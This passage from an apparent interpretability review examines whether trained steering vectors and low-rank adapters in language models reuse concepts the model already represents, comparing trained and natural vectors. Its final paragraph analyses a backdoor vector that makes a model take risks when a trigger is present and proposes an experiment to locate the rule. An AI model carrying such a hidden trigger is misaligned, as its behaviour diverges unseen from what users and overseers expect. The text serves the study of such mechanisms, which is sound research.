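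Ward and colleagues also tried to steer with the directions b at a fixed strength, with inconclusive results. The effects were noticeable only above 50 times the normal activation size, where the model tended to interrupt itself with words such as "Wait". This may mean that the adapters work only when they act at the right tokens. Unlike the vectors of Bozoukov and colleagues, a fixed direction does not seem to replace these adapters.

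Higher-rank adapters can also vary in direction. In *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?*, Okonkwo, Castellanos and colleagues (2026) examined a rank-32 adapter trained on commonsense reasoning. At each token, a few of the 32 components had large strengths, and the rest looked like random noise. The number of large components varied widely between tokens. Setting the small ones to zero preserved accuracy, but keeping the same number of randomly chosen components did not. The adapter evidently relies on different components for different tokens, so a single shared vector would describe it poorly.

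### Can training find a task the model already encodes?

An edit obtained by fine-tuning can also be a task encoding, because "fine-tuning" describes how the edit was obtained and "task encoding" describes how the model uses it. When the weights stay frozen, a trained vector can only use computations that the model can already perform. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as taking risks, and uses it in many situations, and that training finds a direction that activates this representation. This would explain why a model trained only on choices between gambles can describe its attitude to risk.

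Some evidence supports this. The vector extracted from the adapter for safe choices decodes to "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, although the training examples never label an option as safe. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. These vectors presumably use something both versions share. Transfer was much weaker between other models, and in one case it lowered performance.

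The geometry is less encouraging, because the trained vectors for functions and locations have very low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate for the existing representation. This candidate, the natural vector, is the average activation for the real concept ("London") minus that for its codename ("City 12345"), and adding it in early layers also works well. Vectors from different training runs also differ considerably from one another. In the functions task, a trained vector was no closer to the natural vector for its own function than to those for other functions.

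Different vectors could still lead to the same state if later layers respond to them in the same way. One could add the trained vector and the natural one in separate runs and compare the changes they cause several layers later. If these changes converge, the trained vector is probably another way to produce an existing representation. If they remain different but produce the same answers, the trained vector works through a different mechanism. Sinii and colleagues trained two vectors at right angles to their originals and neither performed as well, so not every direction works equally well.

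Even the backdoor vector does not clearly encode a task. It may specify the rule "take risks if the trigger is present", or it may only make the last token attend to the trigger if it is present, while the trigger's own value vector pushes the model towards risk. To test this, an experimenter could keep the trigger's key and replace its value with one that favours the safe option. If the model then chooses the safe option, the backdoor vector only directs attention, and the content at the trigger's position determines the choice. If the model still takes risks, the backdoor vector must carry more of the rule itself. This test would hold the vector to the standard that Shih and colleagues set with their edit of a hidden state.
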